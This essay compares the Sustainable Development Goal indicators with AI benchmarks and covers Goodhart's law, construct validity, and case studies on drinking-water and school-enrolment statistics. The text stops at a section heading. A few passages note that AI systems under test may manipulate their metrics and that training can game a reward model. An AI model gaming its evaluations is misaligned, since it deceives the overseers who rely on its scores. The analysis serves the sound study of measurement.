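# Single indicators in the Sustainable Development Goals and what they suggest about AI benchmarks

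## How development targets and AI systems came to be judged by single numbers

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 broad aims, from ending hunger to protecting the oceans, that all 193 member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 for the years up to 2030. Governments and international agencies judge progress towards them with official statistics, usually one or two for each specific promise. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar measurement problem. They want to know whether a system can write software, or whether it will refuse to help with a crime, and they often answer with a score on a fixed test. In both fields, the number is easier to obtain than the information people want, and it can improve without any change in what it is meant to measure. The UN has revised its statistics in public for a decade, so there is a record of where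 they were misleading and how long they took to fix. Whether that record holds any lesson for AI is an open question.

### Goals, targets and indicators

The 17 Sustainable Development Goals are broad headings. Goal 5, for instance, is to "achieve gender equality and empower all women and girls". Under these goals, governments agreed 169 more specific targets. Target 3.1, one of the clearer ones, is to bring the global maternal mortality ratio below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Only about 30% of the targets specify a level to reach, according to *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a retrospective by the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), the committee that drew up the statistics.

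An indicator is the statistic that officially counts as evidence on a target. Target 3.1, on maternal mortality, has two: the maternal mortality ratio and the share of births with a skilled health worker present. Custodian agencies, which are international bodies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization or UNESCO, define the methods, compile comparable figures, check estimates with the countries concerned and publish the global totals. The United Nations' *SDG monitoring in the AI era* reports that 15% of the 139 targets with enough trend data are on track. Strictly, this figure describes progress on the indicators, since the targets have no other official measure.

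The SDGs replaced the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran from 2000 to 2015. *A Critical Review of the Role of Indicators* (Mair, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the MDGs as treating development as something poor countries did with help from richer ones. The SDGs apply to every country, and the University of Oslo's *A very major achievement* calls their negotiation "truly country-led" and free of the older aid-based outlook. Countries also gained more control over the statistics. International agencies led the group in charge of the MDG indicators, whereas national statistical offices hold the seats on the SDG committee and the agencies attend as observers. An SDG indicator therefore has to be something that both Norway and Niger can produce, and that requirement alone favours simple numbers.

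### How the indicator list came about

Politicians set the development targets first, and statisticians then had to find numbers to measure them. The statisticians had asked for quantifiable targets with deadlines and sent the negotiators 29 technical notes, but their advice had no formal place in the negotiations. Once governments had agreed on the targets, nobody could reopen one on the grounds that it was impossible to measure.

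The first list of indicators predates the committee. In December 2014 the negotiators asked for a preliminary set by the following March. Experts from international agencies submitted proposals, and statistical offices in 70 countries rapidly assessed the resulting 304 provisional indicators. The UN Statistical Commission, the top body of the global statistical system, then set up the committee in March 2015 and asked for a complete framework by March 2016, which in effect left nine months. Between August and December 2015 the committee ran three open consultations, which drew more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. The work was formally technical, but IAEG-SDGs reports that some members had instructions from their governments to oppose sensitive indicators, and that some custodian agencies enlisted national ministries to lobby for indicators whose methods the committee doubted.

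The committee initially aimed for one indicator per target. Social Watch, an international network of citizens' groups, attacked this plan while the list was still a draft. In Social Watch's *Lost in indicators* (2015), Roberto Bissio quoted the draft's instruction that "there should be only one indicator per target" and pointed out that no UN resolution required it. He attributed the instruction to donors, who reportedly wanted no more than 100 indicators in all. The committee soon found the plan unworkable, because many targets combine several aims and no single statistic covers them all.

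Bissio's larger complaint was that around 50 of the 169 targets would be "substantially altered" by an indicator that measured only part of the target or none of it. The consultations removed some of the oddest choices but left similar ones in place, as the current list, the United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals*, shows. Target 15.c is to build global support for fighting poaching. The 2015 draft proposed to measure it by foreign direct investment in forestry. The current indicator is the share of traded wildlife that was poached or trafficked, which is a clear improvement. Target 3.c is to increase both health financing and the number of health workers, but the draft counted only health workers, and so does the current list. Target 17.6 is about international cooperation on science and technology. The draft measured use of the intellectual property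 system, and the current indicator, fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, is hardly closer to the target.

The committee submitted its first framework in March 2016. The Statistical Commission adopted a refined version a year later, and the General Assembly endorsed it in July 2017. At that time, 83 of the 230 indicators still had no internationally agreed method.

### Counting the indicators

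Critics often speak as if each target had a single indicator. The United Nations gives the official totals as 234 unique indicators and 251 entries, because 13 indicators appear under two or three targets each. A count down the list, target by target, gives this:

| Indicators listed for the target | Number of targets | Share of the 169 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 105 | 62% |
| Two | 52 | 31% |
| Three or more | 12 | 7% |

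Most targets, 105 in all, have exactly one indicator, though well over a third have more. All ten ocean targets have one indicator each, while only three of the 13 health targets do. The count of 105 overstates how often a target is judged by a single number, because some indicators contain several statistics. The indicator for target 6.2 covers both sanitation and hand-washing facilities, and target 17.13 has an indicator listed simply as "Macroeconomic Dashboard".

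A target's only indicator may measure the target directly, or it may be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one wants to know. Target 7.2 is to increase the share of renewable energy in the global energy mix, and its only indicator is the renewable share of energy consumption. Target 10.c is to cut the cost of sending money home from abroad, and its only indicator is that cost. One number is enough for these targets, or very nearly. By contrast, Target 5.b is to use technology to promote women's empowerment, and its only indicator is the proportion of people who own a mobile phone, by sex. Target 12.a is to help developing countries build scientific capacity for sustainable consumption, and its only indicator is a figure for installed renewable power, which the list had already used for an energy target.

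A second indicator doesn't necessarily help. Target 16.6 calls for effective, accountable and transparent institutions. Its two indicators are government spending as a proportion of the approved budget, and the proportion of people satisfied with their last experience of public services. A government could do well on both while publishing almost nothing. Deciding how many of the 105 lone indicators are poor proxies takes judgement, and Bissio's figure of about 50 is one critic's estimate, which applied to a draft.

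Even a poor proxy can be useful. Mair and colleagues point out that nearly everyone agrees with "decent work" until someone has to define it for an indicator. The SDG indicators for decent work leave out trade union coverage and working time, both of which the International Labour Organization treats as main indicators. Because the SDG indicators are listed, critics can see this omission and challenge it.

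### Benchmarks in AI

In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, likens benchmarks to standardised tests and gives the example of MS COCO, a collection of images for testing whether a model can recognise and locate objects. The result is usually one number. Benchmarking is older than modern AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to computer buyers, who ran the same program on several machines to decide which to purchase.

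Benchmarks came to dominate AI research largely through one funder. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, backed what was later called the Common Task Framework, in which research groups worked on the same concrete problem and compared their numerical results. The first problems were speech recognition and machine translation. The framework was a response to a real complaint, that the field had accepted attractive theory in place of performance. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with people who worked on language technology through these changes. Older participants remembered "patient money" from DARPA that came with no required deliverables. One attributed the change to Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". Others welcomed the change and recalled that comparing scores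 had brought people together. By then the field had grown too large for researchers to know one another's work through personal acquaintance. The SDG negotiators also had to deal with funders who wanted evidence and a community too large to rely on personal knowledge.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a way of evaluating machine learning systems, and scientists now use them to support claims that their designers never had in mind. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues describe benchmarks as fundamental tools for judging capability and safety. Concluding that a system is capable or safe requires stronger evidence than ranking two systems on a task. It depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the concept that people use it to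 measure.

Suppose a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam, and its makers call it a test of clinical skill. A model answers 95% of the questions correctly. That score may be accurate and still be weak evidence of clinical skill, because each question supplies the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, while a doctor has to find out which facts matter. The same test would have much better construct validity if it were called a test of medical knowledge.

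More generally, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that any static benchmark is a sample from one distribution of problems, so a high score shows that a system makes few errors on that distribution but cannot show that it will perform well once conditions change. The system may still perform well under new conditions, but someone has to test it there to find out.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

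People in both fields use the same maxim to explain bad numbers. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as happened when central banks began to use such regularities to guide monetary policy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern used "target" to mean the number that people try to raise, whereas an SDG target is the aim behind the number.

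The maxim doesn't explain how the link between a metric and its goal breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. A regulator, meaning anyone who uses the metric to make choices, sees only the metric *M*, not the true goal *G*, and accepts the cases where *M* reaches some threshold.

In the regressional variant, *M* equals *G* plus random error. Cases with a high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and a positive error. If *G* and the error both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread, a case that scores 10 has an expected *G* of only 5. Choosing by *M* still beats choosing at random, but it is a mistake to expect a *G* of 10. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

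The extremal variant arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between *M* and *G* no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to foresee because behaviour changes abruptly. In the causal variant, someone intervenes to change *M* by a route that doesn't pass through *G*. In the adversarial variant, other parties with their own aims respond to the regulator's choice of metric. The examples below are invented, except for the indicators' wording and the case of answer length.

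| Variant | In development | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A donor rewards the ten districts with the best survey results, some of which were lucky in the sample. | A laboratory tries fifty versions of a model on a small benchmark and releases the top scorer, whose lead is partly luck. |
| Extremal | A ranking by the ratio of land consumption to population growth (indicator 11.3.1), lowest first, opens with shrinking cities that still sprawl, because their ratio is negative. | Hard training against a model of human ratings yields answers unlike any that people rated. |
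| Causal | An agency hands out phones because women who own one tend to have more say over their lives, when income accounted for both. | Training favours long answers because good answers tend to be long, and answers grow longer without improving. |
| Adversarial | A contractor whose fee depends on how many villagers live within 2 km of an all-season road (indicator 9.1.1) lays gravel that lasts until the inspection. | A developer trains a model on a benchmark's published questions in order to climb the ranking. |

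The answer-length example is a thought experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) about training against a learned stand-in for human judgement. The paper leaves the adversarial variant out of its predictions, on the ground that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately, and warns that its results may break down once models can. In AI, then, the system under test may manipulate the metric, as may the company that built it, whereas with a maternal mortality ratio the risk lies with the officials who report it.

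The harm from optimizing a metric depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the metric is the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the damage is slight. The discrepancy may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If that tail is heavier than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores. Those scores are mostly due to error, and pushing the metric further does harm. Two fields could therefore optimize equally accurate metrics equally hard and get quite different results. Applying this result to a real indicator or benchmark requires knowing how its largest errors are distributed, and ordinary accuracy checks provide little information about that.

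*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the fourfold scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match the original discussions. The second objection matters for comparing fields because regressional error affects every imperfect measure. Finding it in both development statistics and AI scores would do almost nothing to show that the two are alike.

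### Three kinds of failure

For the cases that follow, a coarser division is more useful, one that sorts failures by what would repair them.

Some proxies are too narrow from the start. Broadband subscriptions, for example, never measured scientific cooperation. If broadband spreads while cooperation stays the same, the result is proxy drift, a widening gap between what a proxy shows and the true state of what it stands for. This can happen even when nobody is trying to raise the number. Mair and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of indicator matters. British indicators of poverty centred on the incomes of households with children, while the SDG indicators include the reach of social protection. If a British government cut social protection and raised those families' incomes, poverty would fall by the British indicators and rise by the SDG ones. The remedy for a narrow proxy is a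 better indicator or an additional one.

Other gaps open because people pursue the number. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how this happens in AI. Researchers check a score against existing systems and find that it tracks quality. Developers then build new systems mainly to score well, and because the original check didn't cover these systems, the score's validity can "wear off". *Why machines will still not rule the world* names three routes: training on public data that includes the test items (contamination), reporting results selectively, and tuning a system to its raters' preferences. Fresh tests help against this failure, and so does attaching less reward to the score. Of the three kinds of failure, this is also the hardest to prove. Because a narrow proxy produces gaps too, one has to show that the number was once a good measure of what it stands for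 and that this link weakened under optimisation pressure, which is the strength of the incentives or training process pushing the number in the desired direction.

In false reporting, the number itself is untrue, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks, an example from Manheim and Garrabrant. An audit can catch this. When an indicator measures the wrong thing, as broadband subscriptions do, an audit only makes the figure more exact. Most cases are clearly one kind or the other, but some are borderline. A company that publishes only its best result out of many, for example, reports a true number misleadingly.

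### The argument to test

With these distinctions in place, the case for learning from the SDGs can be stated as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Many SDG targets have a single indicator, and many of those indicators are proxies for something broader.
2. In documented cases the indicator looked better than the true state of the target, sometimes for years.
3. People discovered the gap by measuring the target in some other way, and replacing or supplementing the indicator took a long time.
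4. AI developers and regulators also let single scores stand for broad qualities such as capability and safety.
5. Whatever caused the gaps in development is also at work in AI, at least as strongly.

Single AI scores will diverge from the qualities they are meant to measure, so people who rely on them should arrange in advance for a second measure and a way to revise them.

The count above supports the first half of premise 1. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are matters of record that can be checked case by case. The comparison between development and AI depends on premise 5, and the three kinds of failure show how that premise could be wrong. If the development gaps came mostly from indicators that were too narrow from the start, they are evidence about construct validity and provide almost no evidence about Goodhart's law. They would support a warning that benchmarks measure less than their names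 suggest, but not the claim that benchmarks become worse measures as developers optimize for them. The pressure on the measures also differs. A country's statistics respond to policy over years, if at all, whereas a training process can optimize a score directly, so the AI problem might be worse than the development record suggests, or a different kind of problem.

### Earlier links between the two fields

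A few people have already connected the SDGs with AI metrics, mostly for a different purpose. Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025), a response to a UN agreement on digital cooperation, proposes that a UN scientific panel help "translate SDG indicators into meaningful metrics" for evaluating AI systems and guiding their development. Aspen Digital has since set out a programme for new benchmarks based on the SDGs, beginning with food security. It argues that benchmarks steer research and that little AI research currently addresses hunger, which was the subject of only 3.6% of the 13,592 projects in a database of SDG-related AI work. Under the programme, food security experts would identify the obstacles in their field and work with AI researchers to turn them into benchmark requirements.

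Aspen Digital's proposal treats the SDG indicators as a basis for benchmarks, while the argument in five premises treats their history as a warning. These ideas are somewhat in tension. A benchmark derived from mobile phone ownership would inherit any flaws in phone ownership as a measure of women's empowerment, and would add the pressure of AI development. Aspen Digital acknowledges that benchmarks are imperfect and that the SDGs have been criticized. Its plan to start from the experts' account of the problem, rather than from the official indicators alone, would avoid some of these problems.

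A closer precedent is a talk by Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco at a workshop on measuring AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises the talk under the heading of AI for sustainable development and human rights. Thomas applied Goodhart's law to metrics in general, listed benchmark tasks among the proxies that fall short of what people care about, and recommended combining metrics with qualitative information. The summary does not compare these metrics with the record of the SDG indicators. Within development studies, Koerber, in *Eyes on the data*, blames goal-setting by indicator for part of the world's failure to reach the SDGs, but this bears only on the SDG side of the comparison.

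To test whether lessons from SDG indicators apply to AI benchmarks, a study would have to identify gaps in the indicators, establish what caused them, and check whether the same causes predict which benchmarks fail. No such study is well known, though one may exist, since work on metrics is scattered across many disciplines. For now the comparison rests on an analogy, and its strength depends on the SDG and AI cases used to support it.

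## Drinking water: from improved sources to safe water

Target 7c of the Millennium Development Goals was to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the proportion of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water. The official indicator was the proportion of households using an "improved" source. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency UNICEF have tracked water sources since 1990 through their Joint Monitoring Programme (JMP). The JMP classed piped supplies, public taps, boreholes, protected wells, protected springs and collected rainwater as improved, and open wells, unprotected springs, rivers, tanker trucks and bottled water as unimproved. It treated water from improved sources as safe without requiring tests.

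Bain, Gundry and colleagues (2012) explain in *Accounting for water quality in monitoring access to safe drinking-water* that the classes rested on expert judgement of how likely each type of source was to be clean. They criticise the indicator but call its use "perhaps inevitable". Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012), in *Global Access to Safe Water*, also think there was no credible alternative at the time. The target needed a single percentage that statisticians could trace back to 1990, when no international system for collating water-quality data existed. Censuses and household surveys did record where people got their water, so the JMP used those records.

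### The announcement of March 2012

On 6 March 2012 WHO and UNICEF announced that the world had met the Millennium Development Goal target for drinking water five years early. Their press release, which the Pan American Health Organization republished as *Millennium Development Goal drinking water target met* (2012), uses the phrase "safe drinking water" in its first sentence, but the evidence it gives is that over two billion people gained access to improved sources between 1990 and 2010. By 2010 only 11% of the world's people, or 783 million, still used unimproved sources, which was below the target of 12%.

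Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, called this "a great achievement for the people of the world" in UN News' *World meets goal of boosting access to clean water* (2012). The overview of the underlying report, WHO's *Progress on drinking water and sanitation* (2012), was worded more carefully, giving the result as "measured by the proxy-indicator" that the JMP had used since 2000. UNICEF's director, Anthony Lake, warned against declaring victory too early, according to KFF Health News' *World Achieves MDG For Safe Water Years Before Target Date*. But his figure for people with no safe water, "at least" 783 million, was the number of people using unimproved sources.

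### Studies that tested the water

WHO and UNICEF already had evidence that many improved sources were contaminated. Between October 2004 and April 2005, they ran pilot surveys in eight countries for their Rapid Assessment of Drinking-Water Quality. In each country, teams took a nationally representative sample of about 1,500 water sources, mostly improved types in wide use. They tested for arsenic, fluoride, nitrates and thermotolerant coliforms, a group of bacteria that indicates faecal contamination. WHO and UNICEF released the results for five of the countries in 2010.

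Bain and colleagues used those results to correct the official figures, and their paper appeared online on 20 January 2012, about six weeks before the announcement. For each type of source, they multiplied the share of people using it by the share of tested sources that met WHO guidelines. In Ethiopia, for example, about 20% of people had a piped supply, and 80% of the piped samples passed. Another 7% used protected springs, of which only 43% passed. Adding boreholes and protected wells brings the share of people on improved sources to 37%, but the share on sources that passed comes to only about 25%. Bain and colleagues then fitted trend lines to the corrected figures, following the JMP's own method, and obtained these estimates for 2008:

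| Country | Fall in estimated access to safe water (percentage points) | People without safe water, official (millions) | People without safe water, corrected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua | 16 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Nigeria | 15 | 63.5 | 85.5 |
| Ethiopia | 11 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Tajikistan | 7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Jordan | slight | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The proxy worked well in Jordan, where nearly everyone had piped water from a utility and 98% of samples passed. In Nicaragua, fewer than one in five protected wells passed. Reclassifying a few types of source would not have solved the problem, because the safest type varied by country. Piped water was cleaner than borehole water in Ethiopia but less clean in Nigeria.

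Onda and colleagues extended the correction to the whole world in a paper dated 14 March 2012, eight days after the announcement. They combined national statistics such as income, government effectiveness, rainfall and child diarrhoea into a few summary variables, modelled how contamination varied with them in the five surveyed countries, and used the model to predict contamination in the countries without surveys. They estimated that of the 5.8 billion people using improved sources in 2010, about 1 billion had faecally contaminated water (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.6 billion). Including them raised the estimate of people using unsafe water from 783 million to 1.8 billion, or 28% of the world's population.

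The correction also raised the estimated share of people without safe water in 1990 from 23% to 37%, which moved the target from 12% to 18%. The world was therefore 10 percentage points short of it in 2010, and Onda and colleagues projected that it would still be 8 points short in 2015.

A global estimate from five countries is shaky. The models had four or five data points each, and the confidence interval leaves out any error in the surveys. Onda and colleagues thought their country-level predictions too imprecise to publish. But unless improved sources had become much cleaner since 1990, the announcement that the world had met the target was wrong even if contamination was much rarer than they estimated. Suppose the same fraction *c* of people on improved sources had contaminated water in both years. The share of people without safe water was then 23% + 77%·*c* in 1990 and 11% + 89%·*c*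 in 2010. The second figure is no more than half the first, as the target required, only if *c* is at most about 1%, or perhaps 2% allowing for rounding. Onda and colleagues' estimate implies about 17%.

Later evidence was similar. *Fecal Contamination of Drinking Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a 2014 review, covered 191 studies of improved sources. In 38% of these studies, more than a quarter of the samples contained faecal contamination. The review also found that improved sources give some sanitary protection, so the old indicator had some value.

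### The new indicator

WHO and UNICEF kept the indicator throughout the MDGs. International consultations on a successor began in 2011, before the announcement. In 2012 the JMP and UNICEF's survey programme began developing a standard water test for household surveys. By 2013 JMP working groups had proposed ways to monitor water quality worldwide, as Bain (2014) recounts in *Exposure to faecal contamination*. The new indicator came with the SDGs in 2015, and the JMP published its first global baseline for it in 2017, about twelve years after the field teams had found the contamination.

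The form of the old target probably caused part of the delay. Halving the 1990 level required a 1990 figure for the same quantity, and nobody had representative water tests from that year. Both 2012 papers had to assume that contamination rates from 2004 and 2005 also applied in 1990. A new set of goals could use a different baseline.

SDG target 6.1 is "universal and equitable access to safe and affordable drinking water for all" by 2030. Its indicator, 6.1.1, is the proportion of people using "safely managed" drinking water services. WHO/UNICEF's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) sets out the definition. People must use an improved source, a category that now includes bottled and delivered water, and the source must meet three conditions:

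- It is on the premises, meaning in the dwelling, yard or plot, or someone delivers the water to the household.
- Water is available when needed. Households report having enough, or the supply runs at least 12 hours a day or 4 days a week.
- The water is free from faecal contamination, for which *E. coli* is the main test, and from arsenic and fluoride above WHO's limits.

The lower levels of the ladder UNICEF describes still depend on whether a water source is improved. An improved source counts as a "basic" service if the round trip, including queuing, takes no more than 30 minutes, and as "limited" if it takes longer.

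To combine the conditions, the JMP calculates the share of people who meet each one, separately for urban and rural areas, and takes the lowest of the three. It then averages the urban and rural results, weighted by population. *More Than 4 Billion People Don't Have Access to Clean Water*, in Reader Supported News, gives an example. If 50% of people have water at home, 40% have a consistent supply and 30% have clean water, the JMP reports 30%. That is the highest possible share of people who have all three. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how much the three groups overlap. The JMP often has to take location from household surveys and quality from regulators, and these separate averages don't show the overlap.

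### A worked example: Laos

In Laos, measured access to drinking water depends heavily on the definition. WHO/UNICEF's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025) reports that 93% of rural people and more than 99% of urban people had an improved source on the premises in 2024, but only 25% of rural people and 51% of urban people had an improved source free from contamination.

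Water quality is the condition with the lowest coverage in both the countryside and towns, so safely managed coverage is 25% in the countryside and 51% in towns. The national figure of 35% is consistent with an urban share of about 38%. With the same weights, at least 95% of Laotians had an improved source, so coverage falls by about 60 points when the measure changes from improved sources to safely managed water.

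Laos is also the country where safely managed coverage has risen most since 2015, from 12% to 35%. A count of improved sources could now show almost no further progress there, although most people still lack clean water.

### The latest figures

WHO/UNICEF estimate that 74% of people worldwide had safely managed drinking water in 2024, up from 68% in 2015. That leaves 2.1 billion people without it, a figure the UN was still using in late November 2026 (UN News, carried by allAfrica, 2026). Of those 2.1 billion, 302 million used unimproved sources and 106 million drank surface water. By the logic of the old indicator, only these 408 million people, about 5% of the world's population, would count as lacking safe water. At the current pace, coverage will reach 77% by 2030, and reaching everyone by then would require progress eight times as fast.

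Even this estimate may be too generous. *Mapping safe drinking water use in low- and middle-income countries* (Greenwood, Lauber and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) estimated that only one in three people in 135 such countries used safely managed water. That leaves more than 4 billion people without it, about twice the official number for the whole world. The team trained machine-learning models on household surveys and satellite-derived data, then used them to estimate safe water use in areas without surveys, according to Eawag, the Swiss institute where Greenwood was a doctoral student.

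Greenwood told the news site Semafor, in *Global access to safe drinking water may be significantly overestimated*, that the main reason for the difference was that the team looked at households, whereas the official calculation seemed to work at the level of populations. A household had to meet all the conditions at once to count. In the team's results, faecal contamination, the most common obstacle, affected nearly half the population. A little over half would therefore pass on that condition alone, but only a third met every condition.

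Two members of the JMP's own team, Richard Johnston and Ayça Dönmez, co-wrote the paper, as did Robert Bain, who led the 2012 study of five countries. Greenwood and colleagues combine the conditions in a better way, because the JMP's rule can only overstate how much the conditions overlap. Their total is less certain, since it depends on models for places that nobody surveyed, and surveys typically happen only every five to ten years. The official method, last updated in September 2024, a month after the paper appeared, still takes the lowest of the three shares.

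### What remains unmeasured

The JMP has national estimates of water quality for 160 of the 235 countries and territories it covers, up from 95 in 2017. The share of the world's people living in countries with an estimate rose from 35% to 72% over the same period. India had a national estimate for the first time in 2025, while China still has data only for its towns. To calculate the global total, the JMP gives each of the 75 countries and territories without an estimate the average of its subregion, or of a wider area if the subregion has no data. Coverage is lowest in upper-middle-income countries, where data cover 41% of people, compared with 62% in low-income countries.

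The definition has two further gaps. None of the three conditions concerns price, although the target calls for affordable water. The indicator also applies to the source, which the JMP defines as the point where people collect their water, and water often becomes contaminated before people drink it. In Bangladesh, surveyors found no *E. coli* at the point of collection for 61% of people, but the share fell to 19% at the point of use. In Malawi it fell from 40% to 7%.

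### Too narrow from the start, or worn down by pressure?

Most of the gap comes from an indicator that was too narrow from the start. The JMP classified water sources by their construction, so a contaminated borehole always counted as safe. The figures came from censuses and household surveys, so false reporting isn't the issue. Governments do score themselves on another Goal 6 indicator, for water management.

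The old standard also set a low bar for access to water. It required access to water only at community level, but required a sanitation facility in the household, as *Does Global Progress on Sanitation Really Lag behind Water?* (2014) points out. *Hygiene, Sanitation, and Water* (2010) had already noted that fewer people had a water supply at home than had basic sanitation at home, even though sanitation was supposedly lagging behind.

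The gap between the two counts widened, so this is a case of proxy drift. On Onda and colleagues' figures, the official count understated the share of people without safe water by 14 percentage points in 1990 and 17 in 2010. But they assumed constant contamination rates, so the widening isn't evidence that improved sources got worse. The gap grew because people moved from unimproved sources, which both counts treated as unsafe, to improved ones, some of which were contaminated.

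Pressure to raise the number may have added to the problem. Bain and colleagues point out that the target encouraged governments to install new improved sources but gave them no incentive to maintain the old ones. A ministry could drill boreholes, neglect the existing pipes and still report progress. Showing that this happened would require repeated tests of the same kinds of source from 1990 onwards, and no such series exists. However, Bartram, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Global Monitoring of Water Supply and Sanitation*, credit progress towards the targets with helping to reduce disease.

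The new indicator can at least show a decline in existing services. In Tunisia, safely managed coverage has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2015, because water has become less reliably available and less often clean. Under the old indicator, a Tunisian household with a tap would have counted as having safe water throughout that period.

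## Schooling: from enrolment to learning

The second Millennium Development Goal, universal primary education, had the target that every boy and girl would complete a full course of primary schooling by 2015. Statisticians tracked progress with three indicators: the share of primary-age children enrolled in primary school, the share of first-graders who reach the last grade, and the literacy rate among people aged 15 to 24. Countries often took the literacy rate from censuses that only asked people whether they could read, so it often didn't measure learning directly.

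By these measures schooling improved a great deal. The number of children and teenagers out of school was the flagship education indicator of the MDG years, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). It fell by 127 million between 2000 and 2015, or by a third. Completion rates rose as well:

| | 2000 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
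| Out of school, primary and secondary ages | 27.2% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| Completed primary school | 77% | 84.5% | 88% |
| Completed lower secondary school | 60% | 73% | 78% |
| Completed upper secondary school | 37% | 53% | 61% |

Since 2015 the out-of-school rate has hardly moved, and population growth has pushed the number back up to 273 million.

### Pupils who could not read

The RISE Programme (2020), a research project on school systems in developing countries, cites two results that enrolment figures could not show. In household surveys from more than 50 countries, interviewers asked young women to read a simple sentence. Among those who had finished primary school and gone no further, on average only half could read it without help. Each of these women counted as a success on two MDG measures, enrolment and reaching the last grade. The second result comes from PISA-D, the OECD's international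 school test adapted for developing countries. Across the seven participating countries, only 12% of 15-year-olds enrolled in grade 7 or above reached the SDG minimum in mathematics.

The World Bank combines schooling and learning in one number, learning poverty, which is the share of children who cannot read and understand a simple text by age 10. It counts every child out of school as unable to read. If *s* is the share of children out of school and *d* is the share of pupils below the minimum reading level, learning poverty is *s* + (1 − *s*)·*d*. *An SDG indicator on education is safe, but the fight isn't over* (Edwards, 2024) reports an estimate of 70% for low- and middle-income countries.

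About 10% of primary-age children worldwide are out of school. Using that figure for *s* gives a *d* of about 67%, which means most of the children who cannot read are already in school. If all the out-of-school children enrolled and learned as much as current pupils do, learning poverty would fall only from 70% to 67%.

The push for enrolment may have made the problem worse. The UN Statistics Division reports that the surge of new pupils in the late 1990s and early 2000s severely strained many school systems, and that quality declined in many countries. Part of any such decline, though, comes from a change in who attends school. The children whom fees had kept out mostly came from poorer homes. They gained from enrolling, but their arrival can lower a school's average score even if no pupil learns less than before.

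### Two counts of the same pupils

Enrolment was therefore a narrow proxy for education, and in some countries the enrolment figures were also wrong. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared administrative data with household survey data from African countries. Administrative data come from the people who run a service, such as head teachers who report their pupil numbers to the ministry and clinics that report the vaccinations they give. Survey data come from interviewers who ask families whether each child goes to school or has had a vaccine.

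The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* summarises the researchers' own comparison of official enrolment records with 46 surveys in 21 countries. On average, enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points more in the official records than in the surveys. That was about a third more growth, which implies a rise of roughly 12 points in the records and 9 in the surveys. The researchers found no such bias outside Africa.

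Sandefur and Glassman then looked at what happened when governments abolished school fees. Fees had provided part of schools' income. Afterwards the central government paid a grant for each pupil, so a school's income depended on the number it reported. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the gap between official and survey enrolment rates changed where governments abolished fees with how it changed where they did not. Before countries abolished fees, the official rate was 2.4 points above the survey rate. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points more.

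Kenya and Rwanda were among the worst cases. In January 2003 Kenya's new president, Mwai Kibaki, ended all fees in government primary schools, and donors hailed the policy as a major step towards the MDG of universal primary education (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2011). The education ministry's enrolment rate jumped that year. In the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), Sandefur compared the ministry's figures with two independent household surveys, one from Kenya's statistics bureau and the other from the Demographic and Health Survey, an international programme. The surveys put enrolment at somewhat different levels because their methods differ, but in both it stayed flat, even in 2003.

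The vaccination case involves GAVI, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries. In 2000 it began offering governments $20 for each additional infant who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and it relied on the governments' own records to count them. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the policy led 41 African countries to overstate their coverage by 5%. If 60% of infants had received all three doses, an error of that size would put the official figure at 63%.

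Governments misled foreign donors about vaccines, whereas schools misled their own governments about enrolment, and those governments then used the numbers to decide where to send teachers and textbooks.

### Why this looks like false reporting

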